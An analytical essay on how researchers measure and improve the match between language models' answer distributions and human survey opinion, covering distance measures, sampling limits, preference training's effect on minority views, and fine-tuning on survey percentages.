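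*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which moving probability between any two answers counts the same. The two measures therefore agree on questions with two options. On longer scales, the normalised Wasserstein distance is never larger than total variation, so switching to it can make a model look better but never worse.

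### A divided population

Suppose half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5.

| Model | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Normalised Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gives each answer 20% of the time | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Always answers 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For the model that spreads its answers evenly, total variation is 0.6 because 60% of its answers fall on 2, 3 and 4, which nobody chose. Wasserstein distance is calculated from cumulative shares. At the first four options, the people's cumulative share stays at 50%, while the model's is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The gaps of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 add up to 0.8, and dividing by 4 gives a distance of 0.2.

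Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon distance rank the model that always answers 5 above the even model. The Wasserstein distance reverses this ranking by a wide margin. It also gives 0.5 to any model that always gives the same answer, whether that is 5 or 3, because each step away from one camp is a step towards the other. Total variation rates "always 5" as closer than "always 3" because half the population answers 5 and nobody answers 3.

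The right ranking depends on the question. If the options are degrees of a single attitude, an answer close to the human one should score better than a distant one, but total variation ignores the distance between options. If the question divides people into two opposing groups, "neither agree nor disagree" doesn't approximate either group's view, but the Wasserstein distance still scores it as closer to each group than the opposite answer.

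The Wasserstein distance also requires numbers for the options, so, like the mean, it assumes equal steps between them and depends on the analyst's numbering. Santurkar and colleagues number the options from 1 upwards and leave out refusals. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither" or "about the same", they place it at the mean of the others. Counting steps makes no sense when the options have no order, such as a choice between religions, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses total variation for those questions.

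Using KL divergence as the training loss gives yet another ranking. The even model has a loss of 0.92 (with natural logarithms), and both constant models have an infinite loss. A developer who trains with KL and then reports total variation is therefore optimizing the model for a different quantity from the one they publish.

### Does the choice matter with real answers?

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, and a fine-tuned version of each. The models answered 59 economic questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, once for the American public as a whole and once for each of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. That gave 21 comparisons between a base model and a blind guess of 25% for each of the four options. The base models beat the blind guess in 20 of these comparisons by Wasserstein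 distance, but in only 11 by total variation. How much base models seem to know about American opinion therefore depends on the measure, probably because they often put their probability on an option next to the right one.

The even distribution did worse under Wasserstein here, but better in the five-point example. Which way the score moves depends on how the human answers are distributed, so no general correction can convert one score into the other.

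*SimBench* (2025) scores models by total variation, and its comparisons between models stayed consistent under Jensen–Shannon divergence and rank correlation. But neither alternative accounts for how far apart answers are on the scale, so the check doesn't test for the kind of disagreement shown in the five-point example.

All three distances can also miss things that matter to people using the results, such as which answer is most popular. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 1,000 characters built from survey answers, and others built from film reviews or shopping histories. On one question, 53% of real people preferred one statement and 46% another, while the simulation had 45% and 54%. Total variation was only 0.08, but the simulation's most common answer was the wrong one. On a question about spending on big cities, the simulation ranked the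 three options in the same order as people did but gave the most popular one 98%, compared with 58% among people, for a total variation of 0.41. A statistical baseline without characters had the lowest total variation on the General Social Survey, an American study, but its top answer matched people's on only 45% of the questions, compared with 67% to 77% for the simulations.

A model can miss a small minority's answer entirely with little effect on its total variation. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% has a total variation of 0.1. A model that predicted 60%, 30% and 10% would score the same, although it keeps the minority's answer. KL is infinite for the first model but small for the second.

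### The two founding benchmarks

Two 2023 studies established this kind of scoring. In one, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew's American polls. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it. Their alignment score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions.

To help interpret the scores, they also scored groups of people against each other. Most models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any model. Models trained on human feedback scored worse than base models, even though that training is meant to bring them closer to people. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were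 closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. All nine models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly.

Part of the decline came from less varied answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions, and it tended to choose the most common answer among liberals and moderates. Its distributional score did not show it to be highly representative of Democrats, because real Democrats disagree with one another, but a test that compared only top answers would have.

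Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 Pew and WVS questions. For each country, their similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over questions. Many questions have answer options that run from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", but the measure treats these options as unrelated categories. When the prompt didn't mention a country, the answers of the Anthropic model they tested were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

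Naming a country in the prompt moved the overall scores towards that country, but on one item the model went from almost ignoring a minority view to presenting it as the view of most Russians. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model's default probability for that answer was 0.8%. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, it rose to 73.9%, while the probability of "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose, was 0.5%. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

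### Three ways to read a model's answers

Before researchers can calculate any distance, they have to extract the model's distribution, and each of the three usual methods has a weakness. Reading the probabilities of the answer letters, known as *token probabilities*, is exact and takes little computation, but it requires access to those probabilities and assumes that the model would begin its reply with a letter. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers works with any chatbot but takes more computation and adds random error. Asking the model to state percentages tests what it can report about a population but doesn't show how it would answer for itself.

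*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared token probabilities and stated percentages with a variant of repeated sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in one reply. In the first test, the prompt gave the model a coin's exact bias and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias, while the sets of 30 flips and the stated percentages were much closer.

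They then asked models to answer as members of particular groups, using questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey on which books people would like to read. The table gives the average total variation, on which a blind guess scored 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | Row of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
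| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

GPT-4 was the best of these three models when scored on its stated percentages but the worst when scored on its token probabilities, where all three did worse than a blind guess. The founding benchmarks used token probabilities, so their low scores partly reflect how these models concentrate probability on one answer letter. When people tried to guess the percentages for American groups and for readers, their average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same two sets of questions. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's lead over people very encouraging, since people are known to misjudge what their political opponents think.

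More recent models show a similar split. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer as an interviewee in its own words, the base version did much better than the fine-tuned one, with a total variation of 0.263 compared with 0.458. When they asked for percentages instead, the fine-tuned version did slightly better, at 0.213 compared with 0.236. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stated percentages, reached 0.142, about half the error of a blind guess. Fine-tuning seems to make models better at describing a range of opinion while making their own answers more alike.

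None of these ways of reading a model's answers is very stable. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put WVS questions to models in different wordings, with the options reversed or relabelled. The answers changed considerably whether the researchers used letter probabilities, the probability of the full answer text or repeated samples. Small samples also often miss rare opinions. If a model gives an option a 10% probability, there is an 81% chance that the option never appears in five samples at a common setting that favours likely answers. Shen and colleagues also note that stability isn't enough, because a method that assigned equal probability to every option would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

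They also tested whether the models' survey answers predict anything beyond the questionnaire. The models rated possible actions in everyday situations, such as taking elderly parents into one's home or looking for an assisted living facility. These ratings were only weakly related to the values the models had expressed on the matching survey questions.

### Why Mongolia came second

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to state percentages for 144 WVS questions and scored those percentages against survey data from 66 countries and territories. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.8621. The match between DeepSeek-R1 and Mongolia was "surprisingly high", and they suggest the model may have picked up indirect signals from regional media.

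A year later, *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026), by the same researchers, gave a simpler explanation. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 for OLMo-3.1-32B, a model trained on virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and so are OLMo's stated percentages. The researchers calculated the score that a perfectly even distribution would get.

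| Country | OLMo's stated percentages | Equal percentages for all options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

The scores for the United States and Mongolia are nearly identical, but OLMo improves on the even distribution almost four times as much for the United States. GPT-5's average of 0.86 doesn't necessarily indicate a close match either, since giving every answer an equal percentage, without using the questions at all, gets the same score for Mongolia.

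The study also compared the stated percentages with the token probabilities when the prompt asked for a typical respondent from a given country. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of WVS questions, averaged over three models. So a model can state percentages that match a country well but, when asked to answer as someone from there, choose an option to which it gave only the second- or third-highest percentage.

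To fix this, Liu and colleagues blend the two distributions, giving the token probabilities enough weight that the blend's top answer usually matches the model's own. Across six models and three sets of questions, agreement on the top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, while total variation from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. With the blend, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for OLMo. The blend is hard to interpret, though, because it mixes the model's description of a population with the model's own answers. Reporting the score of an even distribution beside each country's score is easier and reveals the same problem.

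### Errors that cancel

Wu and Bodhwani's case of two groups whose percentages a model swaps belongs to a wider family. Write $P_H$ for the human shares, $P_M$ for the model's, and $w_g$ for the weight of group $g$. The overall error for an answer $y$ is then

$$P_M(y)-P_H(y)=\sum_g w_g\,\big[P_M(y\mid g)-P_H(y\mid g)\big]$$

The terms in brackets can be positive or negative, so an excess in one group can offset a shortage in another. Total variation for the whole population is therefore never larger than the average over the groups, and it can be zero even when the model is badly wrong about every group. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large one agree with a statement. All three models below exactly match the 50% agreement in the whole population.

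| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall | Average error within groups | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% | – | 60 points |
| Model that answers everyone alike | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Model that reverses the groups | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points | −60 points |
| Model that follows a stereotype | 100% | 0% | 50% | 20 points | 100 points |

A model that gives everyone the same answers can't get its average error within groups below 30 points here, whatever percentage it gives. A model can do better only by adapting its answers to the group, which risks stereotyping. The stereotyping model has the smallest error within groups, although it allows no disagreement inside either of them. Its fault shows in the last column, which is a reason to report the gaps between groups as well as the errors within them.

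Real models err in the direction shown in the last row. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models as simulated respondents to the General Social Survey and the WVS. The models reproduced the overall percentages reasonably well but made the gaps between groups two to four times as large. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% in the models' answers. Larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. A company that used the simulations to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong one at least half the time.

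### The limit set by sampling error

Even a model that knew the true percentages in every country would not get a perfect score, because the human side of the comparison comes from a sample. A sample share misses the true share by about 0.8 standard errors on average, so the expected total variation of a perfect model is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\pi n}}$$

where $p_i$ is the true share of option $i$ and $n$ is the number of respondents. With five equally popular options, this is 0.025 for 1,000 respondents and 0.08 for 100. For a group of eleven people, the smallest that Jian and colleagues accepted, it is 0.24. Averaging over more questions doesn't remove this error. A distance can't be negative, so chance differences push it up on every question.

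The same formula applies to the model's distribution when researchers estimate it by counting sampled answers. Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers from the true human distributions and got an average total variation of 0.115. Some of the gap between GPT-4's rows of 30 answers and its stated percentages therefore comes from counting so few answers.

Researchers can estimate the limit by comparing one sample of people with another. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) repeatedly resampled the respondents in OpinionQA and measured how far each new sample was from the original. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.031, compared with 0.178 for a blind guess. Llama 3 70B, the best model they prompted without examples or further training, scored 0.138, a little over a quarter of the way from the blind guess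 to the resampling average.

Correlations have a ceiling for the same reason. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) split each society's respondents into two halves and compared the two halves' average ratings of behaviour in everyday situations. About a fifth of the variance between societies was sampling noise. A model that predicted every society's true average exactly would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.90 with the survey.

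Significance tests allow for chance, but they can be too strict. Łajewska and colleagues tested whether simulated and human answers could have come from the same distribution, and at most 3% of the questions passed in each of their main comparisons. With thousands of respondents, even differences too small to matter fail such a test. Their test for the top answer is more useful, because it accepts any option that the survey can't reliably distinguish from the most popular one.

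Sampling error also biases comparisons between countries. With five equally popular options, a model that matched each country's true distribution exactly would have an expected total variation of 0.025 from a sample of 1,000 respondents, but only 0.013 from the WVS's Canadian sample of 4,018. The model would appear slightly better aligned with Canadians because more of them were interviewed.

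## Can models be made to reproduce the distribution of human values?

Researchers have tried to bring models' answers closer to people's by rewording prompts, simulating whole populations, and training models on survey results. Most of these attempts start with a model that has already had preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference training settles disagreements between raters in its own way, and it tends to make the distribution of human answers harder to match.

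### What preference training does when raters disagree

Developers fit the reward model's scores, written $r(a)$ for answer $a$, so that they predict how many raters will prefer one answer to another:

$$\text{share preferring } a \text{ to } b = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

The formula predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and that 73% will choose an answer that scores one point higher than the other. It suits raters who want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish them from raters who want different things. If 60% prefer an answer, the data look the same whether everyone leans slightly towards it or 40% firmly reject it.

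Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model trained on such a mixture ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. The result holds because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

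Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, and the model produces three answers: "go", "stay", and a clumsily worded version of "stay". Suppose also that 60% of raters rank them in that order, and the other 40% rank them "stay", "clumsy stay", "go".

| | Preferred to "go" | Preferred to "stay" | Preferred to "clumsy stay" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
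| "Stay" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| "Clumsy stay" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters put "go" first, but "stay" gets the highest score. The fitted reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer "stay" to "go", when only 40% do. Without the clumsy answer, "go" would have won by 60% to 40%. What a model learns therefore depends partly on which answers were compared, and collecting more ratings of the same answers doesn't help.

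Borda counts also reward strategic voting. The 60% who prefer "go" could make it win by falsely ranking the clumsy "stay" above the good one, which would cut the good one's average to 40%.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose one point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 20, the average gain is 3.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone. It also warns that giving extreme preferences more weight could be dangerous,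 since some people strongly want terrible things.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each answer instead of one, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model learned from only one kind of rating. The lower figure indicated that the raters were following different instructions, although the model had not been given that information. Differences between cultures are subtler than the difference between these instructions, so they may be harder to detect.

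Another option is to have raters compare three answers at a time instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers need these larger comparisons when raters differ in ways nobody recorded. For example, if half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because in the first nobody puts B on top.

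### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

When developers train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The solution they aim for is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability the model gave answer $a$ at the start, $\pi(a)$ is the probability after training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution.

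Suppose only "go" and "stay" are available, the model initially recommends each half the time, and 60% of raters prefer "go". The gap between the scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model recommends "go" 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Jian and colleagues used for DPO in their study of 59 countries, it recommends "go" 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this solution exactly, but it moves the model in this direction. A small $\beta$ makes sense if the 40% were mistaken, because the majority's answer is then probably better, but if they simply have different values, there is no good reason to almost eliminate their answer.

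Santurkar et al. and Grief-Albert et al. each compared fine-tuned models with base models and found that real models' answers narrow in a similar way after fine-tuning. Neither comparison separates the effect of preference training from that of other fine-tuning.

Jian and colleagues isolated that step better. They used two methods to further train five small instruction-following models on preference data. The trained models mostly came no closer to the survey answers, and in most versions the differences in accuracy between countries stayed the same or grew. Training on human raters' preferences reduced accuracy less than training on preferences labelled by a GPT model. The raters had judged helpfulness and harmlessness, so there was little reason to expect their preferences to improve predictions of survey answers, such as Kenyans' views on divorce.

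### Asking for a country's answers

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than changing the training. Wedgwood and colleagues presented the most recent large test in July 2026, covering 13 countries and seven languages. The table shows how far two of their prompts moved each model towards the human answers, compared with asking the same question in English without naming a country. A negative number means the model moved away from the human answers.

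| Model | Local language, no country named | Predicting the answer of someone from the country | Questions answered when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.034 | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 92.7% |

Translating the question barely changed the results or made them worse. Prediction improved the results for every model. Gemini had a narrow lead, but this is hard to interpret because the model left a fifth of the questions unanswered.

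The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose people's answers differ from the models' defaults in several obvious ways, above all on religion. For the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.025 at most, and Qwen got worse. Questions about trust and democracy remained difficult. For example, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report, though fear may inflate that figure. Regional models didn't do better for their own regions. Jais, an Arabic model, moved away from the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans by 0.022 when asked to predict them, while GPT-5.4 moved towards them by 0.114.

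This test provides little evidence about whether a model can reproduce a distribution. Its 21,008 answers amount to one for each combination of model, question, country and prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided population. On freedom and equality, the best possible single answer for the United States, "freedom", is still 0.233 away from the American response distribution. The results support the weaker claim that prompts can move an answer in the right direction.

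Language may help more when the prompt also says whom to imitate. In their most striking case, Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, to answer as Jordanians would when forced to choose between freedom and security. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security. The model gave freedom a probability of 100% when prompted in English, but gave security 79.2% when prompted in Arabic. Across the models and languages they tried, the gains were uneven, and a few models did worse in Arabic or Spanish than in English.

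### Building a population out of prompts

Prompting a model once per country requires it to summarise millions of people at once. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, instead described respondents one at a time. They turned each of a real person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into a short description of that person's values. They then asked a model to answer other survey questions as that person and averaged its probabilities over many such people.

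They tried this with twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in nine countries and territories from the edges of the map and in the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, it estimated the average answer more accurately than prompts that gave only a country or a person's age, sex and education. Accuracy improved most for places that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana. Describing values in words also worked better than pasting in the survey answers.

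Even so, the simulated populations had much less variety than the real ones. Abels and colleagues corrected this afterwards with the formula

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta k}$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$. Raising $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, which also drags the mean towards the middle of the scale. The second factor pulls it back, with $\beta$ (unrelated to the training penalty above) chosen to restore the original mean. Here is what happens to an imaginary model's answers with $T = 2$:

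| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 1.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 3.84 |
| Flattened only | 5.8% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 51.6% | 12.9% | 3.54 |
| Flattened, mean restored | 2.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 56.7% | 19.5% | 3.84 |

Abels and colleagues set $T$ for each question using people's answers to the other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. But the extra variety comes from the formula and the survey, not the model. The formula also can't split a single bell-shaped peak into separate peaks for two opposing groups, so in the divorce example it would correct the distribution for a country like E but not for one like D.

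Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested whether simulated populations reproduce the way people's values relate to one another. They told models to place great importance on one of ten basic values, such as power or tradition, and mixed the answers in different proportions. With equal proportions, the similarity to the human pattern averaged 79.4 out of 100 across seven open models. It rose to 82.8 when the proportions followed research on how common each dominant value is among people. About 53% of people have no dominant value, and the model given no such instructions was the best substitute for them.

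### Training on percentages

Fine-tuning can build the response distribution into the model itself. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on American survey questions with the loss

$$-\sum_i P_{\text{human}}(o_i)\,\log P_{\text{model}}(o_i)$$

This *cross-entropy* differs from Cao and colleagues' Kullback–Leibler loss only by an amount the model can't change, so training on either has the same goal.

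The average Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen in training. Flattening the original model's output by the same amount for every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so a good part of the improvement came from making the model less certain. The rest required the model to learn something about which answers people give.

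Training the model on questions about one subject, such as religion or politics, improved its answers on nearly every other subject. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions, after training on COVID-19 or politics. However, the training also made the model do worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that learning to spread its probability over lettered options made the model less sure of the letter even when only one answer is correct.

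Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, added a second stage of training because they noticed that a model may be wrong about how many people like sports cars but right that younger people like them more. After ordinary training on percentages, their method compares pairs of groups that differ in one characteristic, such as living in a city or in the countryside. It estimates the typical shift in answers between such groups and trains the model to reproduce it, which helps most with small groups whose own percentages are unreliable. The method assumes, for example, that city and countryside opinions differ in the same way whatever people's age or religion. Where that isn't true, the model will still be trained towards the typical shift.

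They tested it on the World Values Survey with questions and populations absent from the training data. The table gives the Wasserstein distances for Qwen3-32B, the largest model they trained. The middle column shows results for the method used by Suh and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues.

| | Prompt only | Trained on percentages | Second stage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
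| New populations | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Both new | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

Ordinary training on survey percentages reduced the distance between the model and human distributions by 25% to 40%. The second stage reduced it further, but it helped least when both the questions and the people were new, which is the case that matters most for countries without surveys.

Huang and colleagues also included a comparison that other researchers often omit. They gave the model a small sample of people's answers to a question and tested whether it could estimate the full survey's result better than the sample alone. Averaged over five surveys (and on a different scale from the table), the sample alone was 0.135 away from the full result. Ordinary training on percentages reached 0.119 and the two-stage method 0.103, while the untrained model was 0.942 away. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore came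 from the interviews, but the model still reduced the number of interviews needed for a given accuracy by 53% to 69%.

The direction of the loss affects how strongly a model is penalized for leaving out minority views. Cao and colleagues weight each option by the share of people who chose it, whereas Huang and colleagues weight it by the model's own probability. Suppose people split 90% to 10% and a model gives the minority's answer zero probability. The first loss is infinite, and the second is only 0.105. Both losses are zero for a perfect match, but when a model can't match the whole distribution, the second penalizes it much less for leaving out small groups.

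### Training only on people who agree

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, took nearly the opposite approach. They described each WVS respondent by eleven characteristics, including country, age, religion, income and occupation. If respondents with identical descriptions gave different answers to a question, the researchers dropped that question for the group. They trained models to write out how such a person's characteristics might affect their answer and then choose one, and rewarded the models only for choosing the exact answer recorded in the survey.

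A model trained this way can still produce a varied population, because different descriptions lead to different answers, but disagreement among people with the same description disappears. Zhu and colleagues regard that disagreement as noise from unrecorded causes. They found that a model trained with the divided groups included was less accurate (46.5%) than one trained without them (47.9%). But the test questions seem to come from the same filtered data, which favours the model trained without those groups.

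The filter is also less strict than it sounds. Only 32.8% of the examples shared a description with another example, so most groups probably contained only one person, whose answer DVMap counted as consensus because there was no other respondent to compare it with.

The trained version of Qwen3-8B predicted 48.6% of answers correctly for new combinations of characteristics, compared with 48.5% for the much larger GPT-4o and 45.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In eight countries absent from the training data, accuracy rose by 16.2 points for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and by 5.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. On new kinds of value questions, the two larger models chose the right answer more often, but their overall distributions moved slightly further from the human ones. Accuracy was also lowest where people disagreed most (a correlation of −0.86), so a method like this works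 best on the questions where a value target is least controversial.

### Better aligned, less diverse

The most worrying result on fine-tuning comes from *Aligned but Flattened* (September 2026). Zhang, Xu and Zhang trained six open models with four to nine billion parameters on WVS answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Bolivia and the United States. They then had the models play 80 other respondents per country, each described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and answer 31 questions in three wordings.

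The alignment score measured how close the model's answer was to the answer of the person it was playing, with partial credit for close answers on ordered scales. The diversity score measured how much the model's answers differed when it played people from different countries. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
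| Different options chosen per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers matching the most common human one | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |

Alignment rose for all six models, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 2 and 11.9 for Mistral, but diversity fell sharply. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data made little difference. In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points of alignment but ended with a diversity score of 0.5, meaning it answered almost identically for everyone. For one Nigerian profile, a Qwen model's score fell from 51.5 to 37.6 even though its average improved.

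The scoring explains part of this. When people disagree and a model gets one guess per person, always guessing the most common answer is a good strategy unless the description reveals who thinks differently. But the models didn't always find the best guess. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. The researchers suggest this was a safe middle position. Under their scoring formula, though, "somewhat" would have earned about five points more, so the models don't seem to have collapsed onto that answer by optimising their score.

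The human figure of 37.9 is also hard to interpret because it includes disagreement between individuals. If two countries both split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a person from one will disagree with a person from the other half the time, even though the countries don't differ. A model that gave everyone in a country the country's typical answer would score below 37.9 without erasing any difference between countries. The fall in the models' scores from their own starting points is therefore better evidence of flattening than their gap from the human figure.

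Does the result extend to training on whole distributions? The models in *Aligned but Flattened* learned from one person's answer at a time, and this alone shouldn't cause a collapse. If 60 people answer A and 40 answer B, the total loss is

$$-60\log P_{\text{model}}(A) - 40\log P_{\text{model}}(B)$$

which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. With plenty of data, individual answers and percentages therefore lead to the same place. With 20 people per country and detailed descriptions, most descriptions come with a single answer, and nothing shows the model that a similar person might have answered differently. Percentages supply that information directly.

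The test also counted only the models' answers, not the probabilities behind them. A model that has learned the 60–40 split but always gives its most likely answer will say A every time. Some of the missing diversity may therefore have remained in the probabilities, but not all of it, since the untrained models took the same test and their answers varied much more.

Models trained on percentages seem to do better on this point. In one of Jo's example questions, on education spending, 53.8% of Americans choose the most popular option and the rest are spread over three others. A model that always chose the most popular option would be 0.21 away from the Americans' answers, well above the average of 0.13 that Jo's trained model reached on new questions. Jo's model therefore can't have put all its weight on one answer to every question. But the average distance can fall while differences between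 countries shrink, and Jo's American data can't show whether that happens. Huang and colleagues tested populations better suited to checking this, and the distances fell there too.

I therefore expect training on percentages to flatten models less than training on a few individuals does, but the problem may persist in larger models. These four studies fine-tuned models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters on survey data. The evidence for newer commercial models such as GPT-5.4 comes from prompting, which still produced simulated populations that were too uniform until a formula was applied to spread them out.

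### Accurate on average, unequal across countries

A method that improves a model's average accuracy can still leave it much less accurate for some countries than for others. Jian and colleagues measured this inequality in their 59-country study, using nine open models from 2023 and 2024. They scored accuracy as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, then divided the standard deviation of the countries' scores by the average score. A result of zero means the model is equally accurate for every country.

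GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy, 0.739, but it was among the more unequal models, at 0.0486. ChatGLM3-6B, an older and smaller model from the same family, was the most equal, at 0.0286, and Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested, was the least equal, at 0.0546. Accuracy was generally higher for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better-rated governments.

GLM-4-9B's predictions for Iraq are an example of low accuracy. More than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. The model predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of all the questions, its predictions for Iraqis were closer to Americans' real answers than to Iraqis'.

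Equality alone is a poor goal, however. ChatGLM3-6B, the more equal model, has an average accuracy of about 0.68, while a country one standard deviation below GLM-4-9B's average still scores about 0.70. GLM-4-9B would therefore represent that country's people better than ChatGLM3-6B represents those of a typical country. A developer who chose the more equal model would mostly lower accuracy for well-predicted countries without raising it for the others. It is better to track the lowest country score together with the average.

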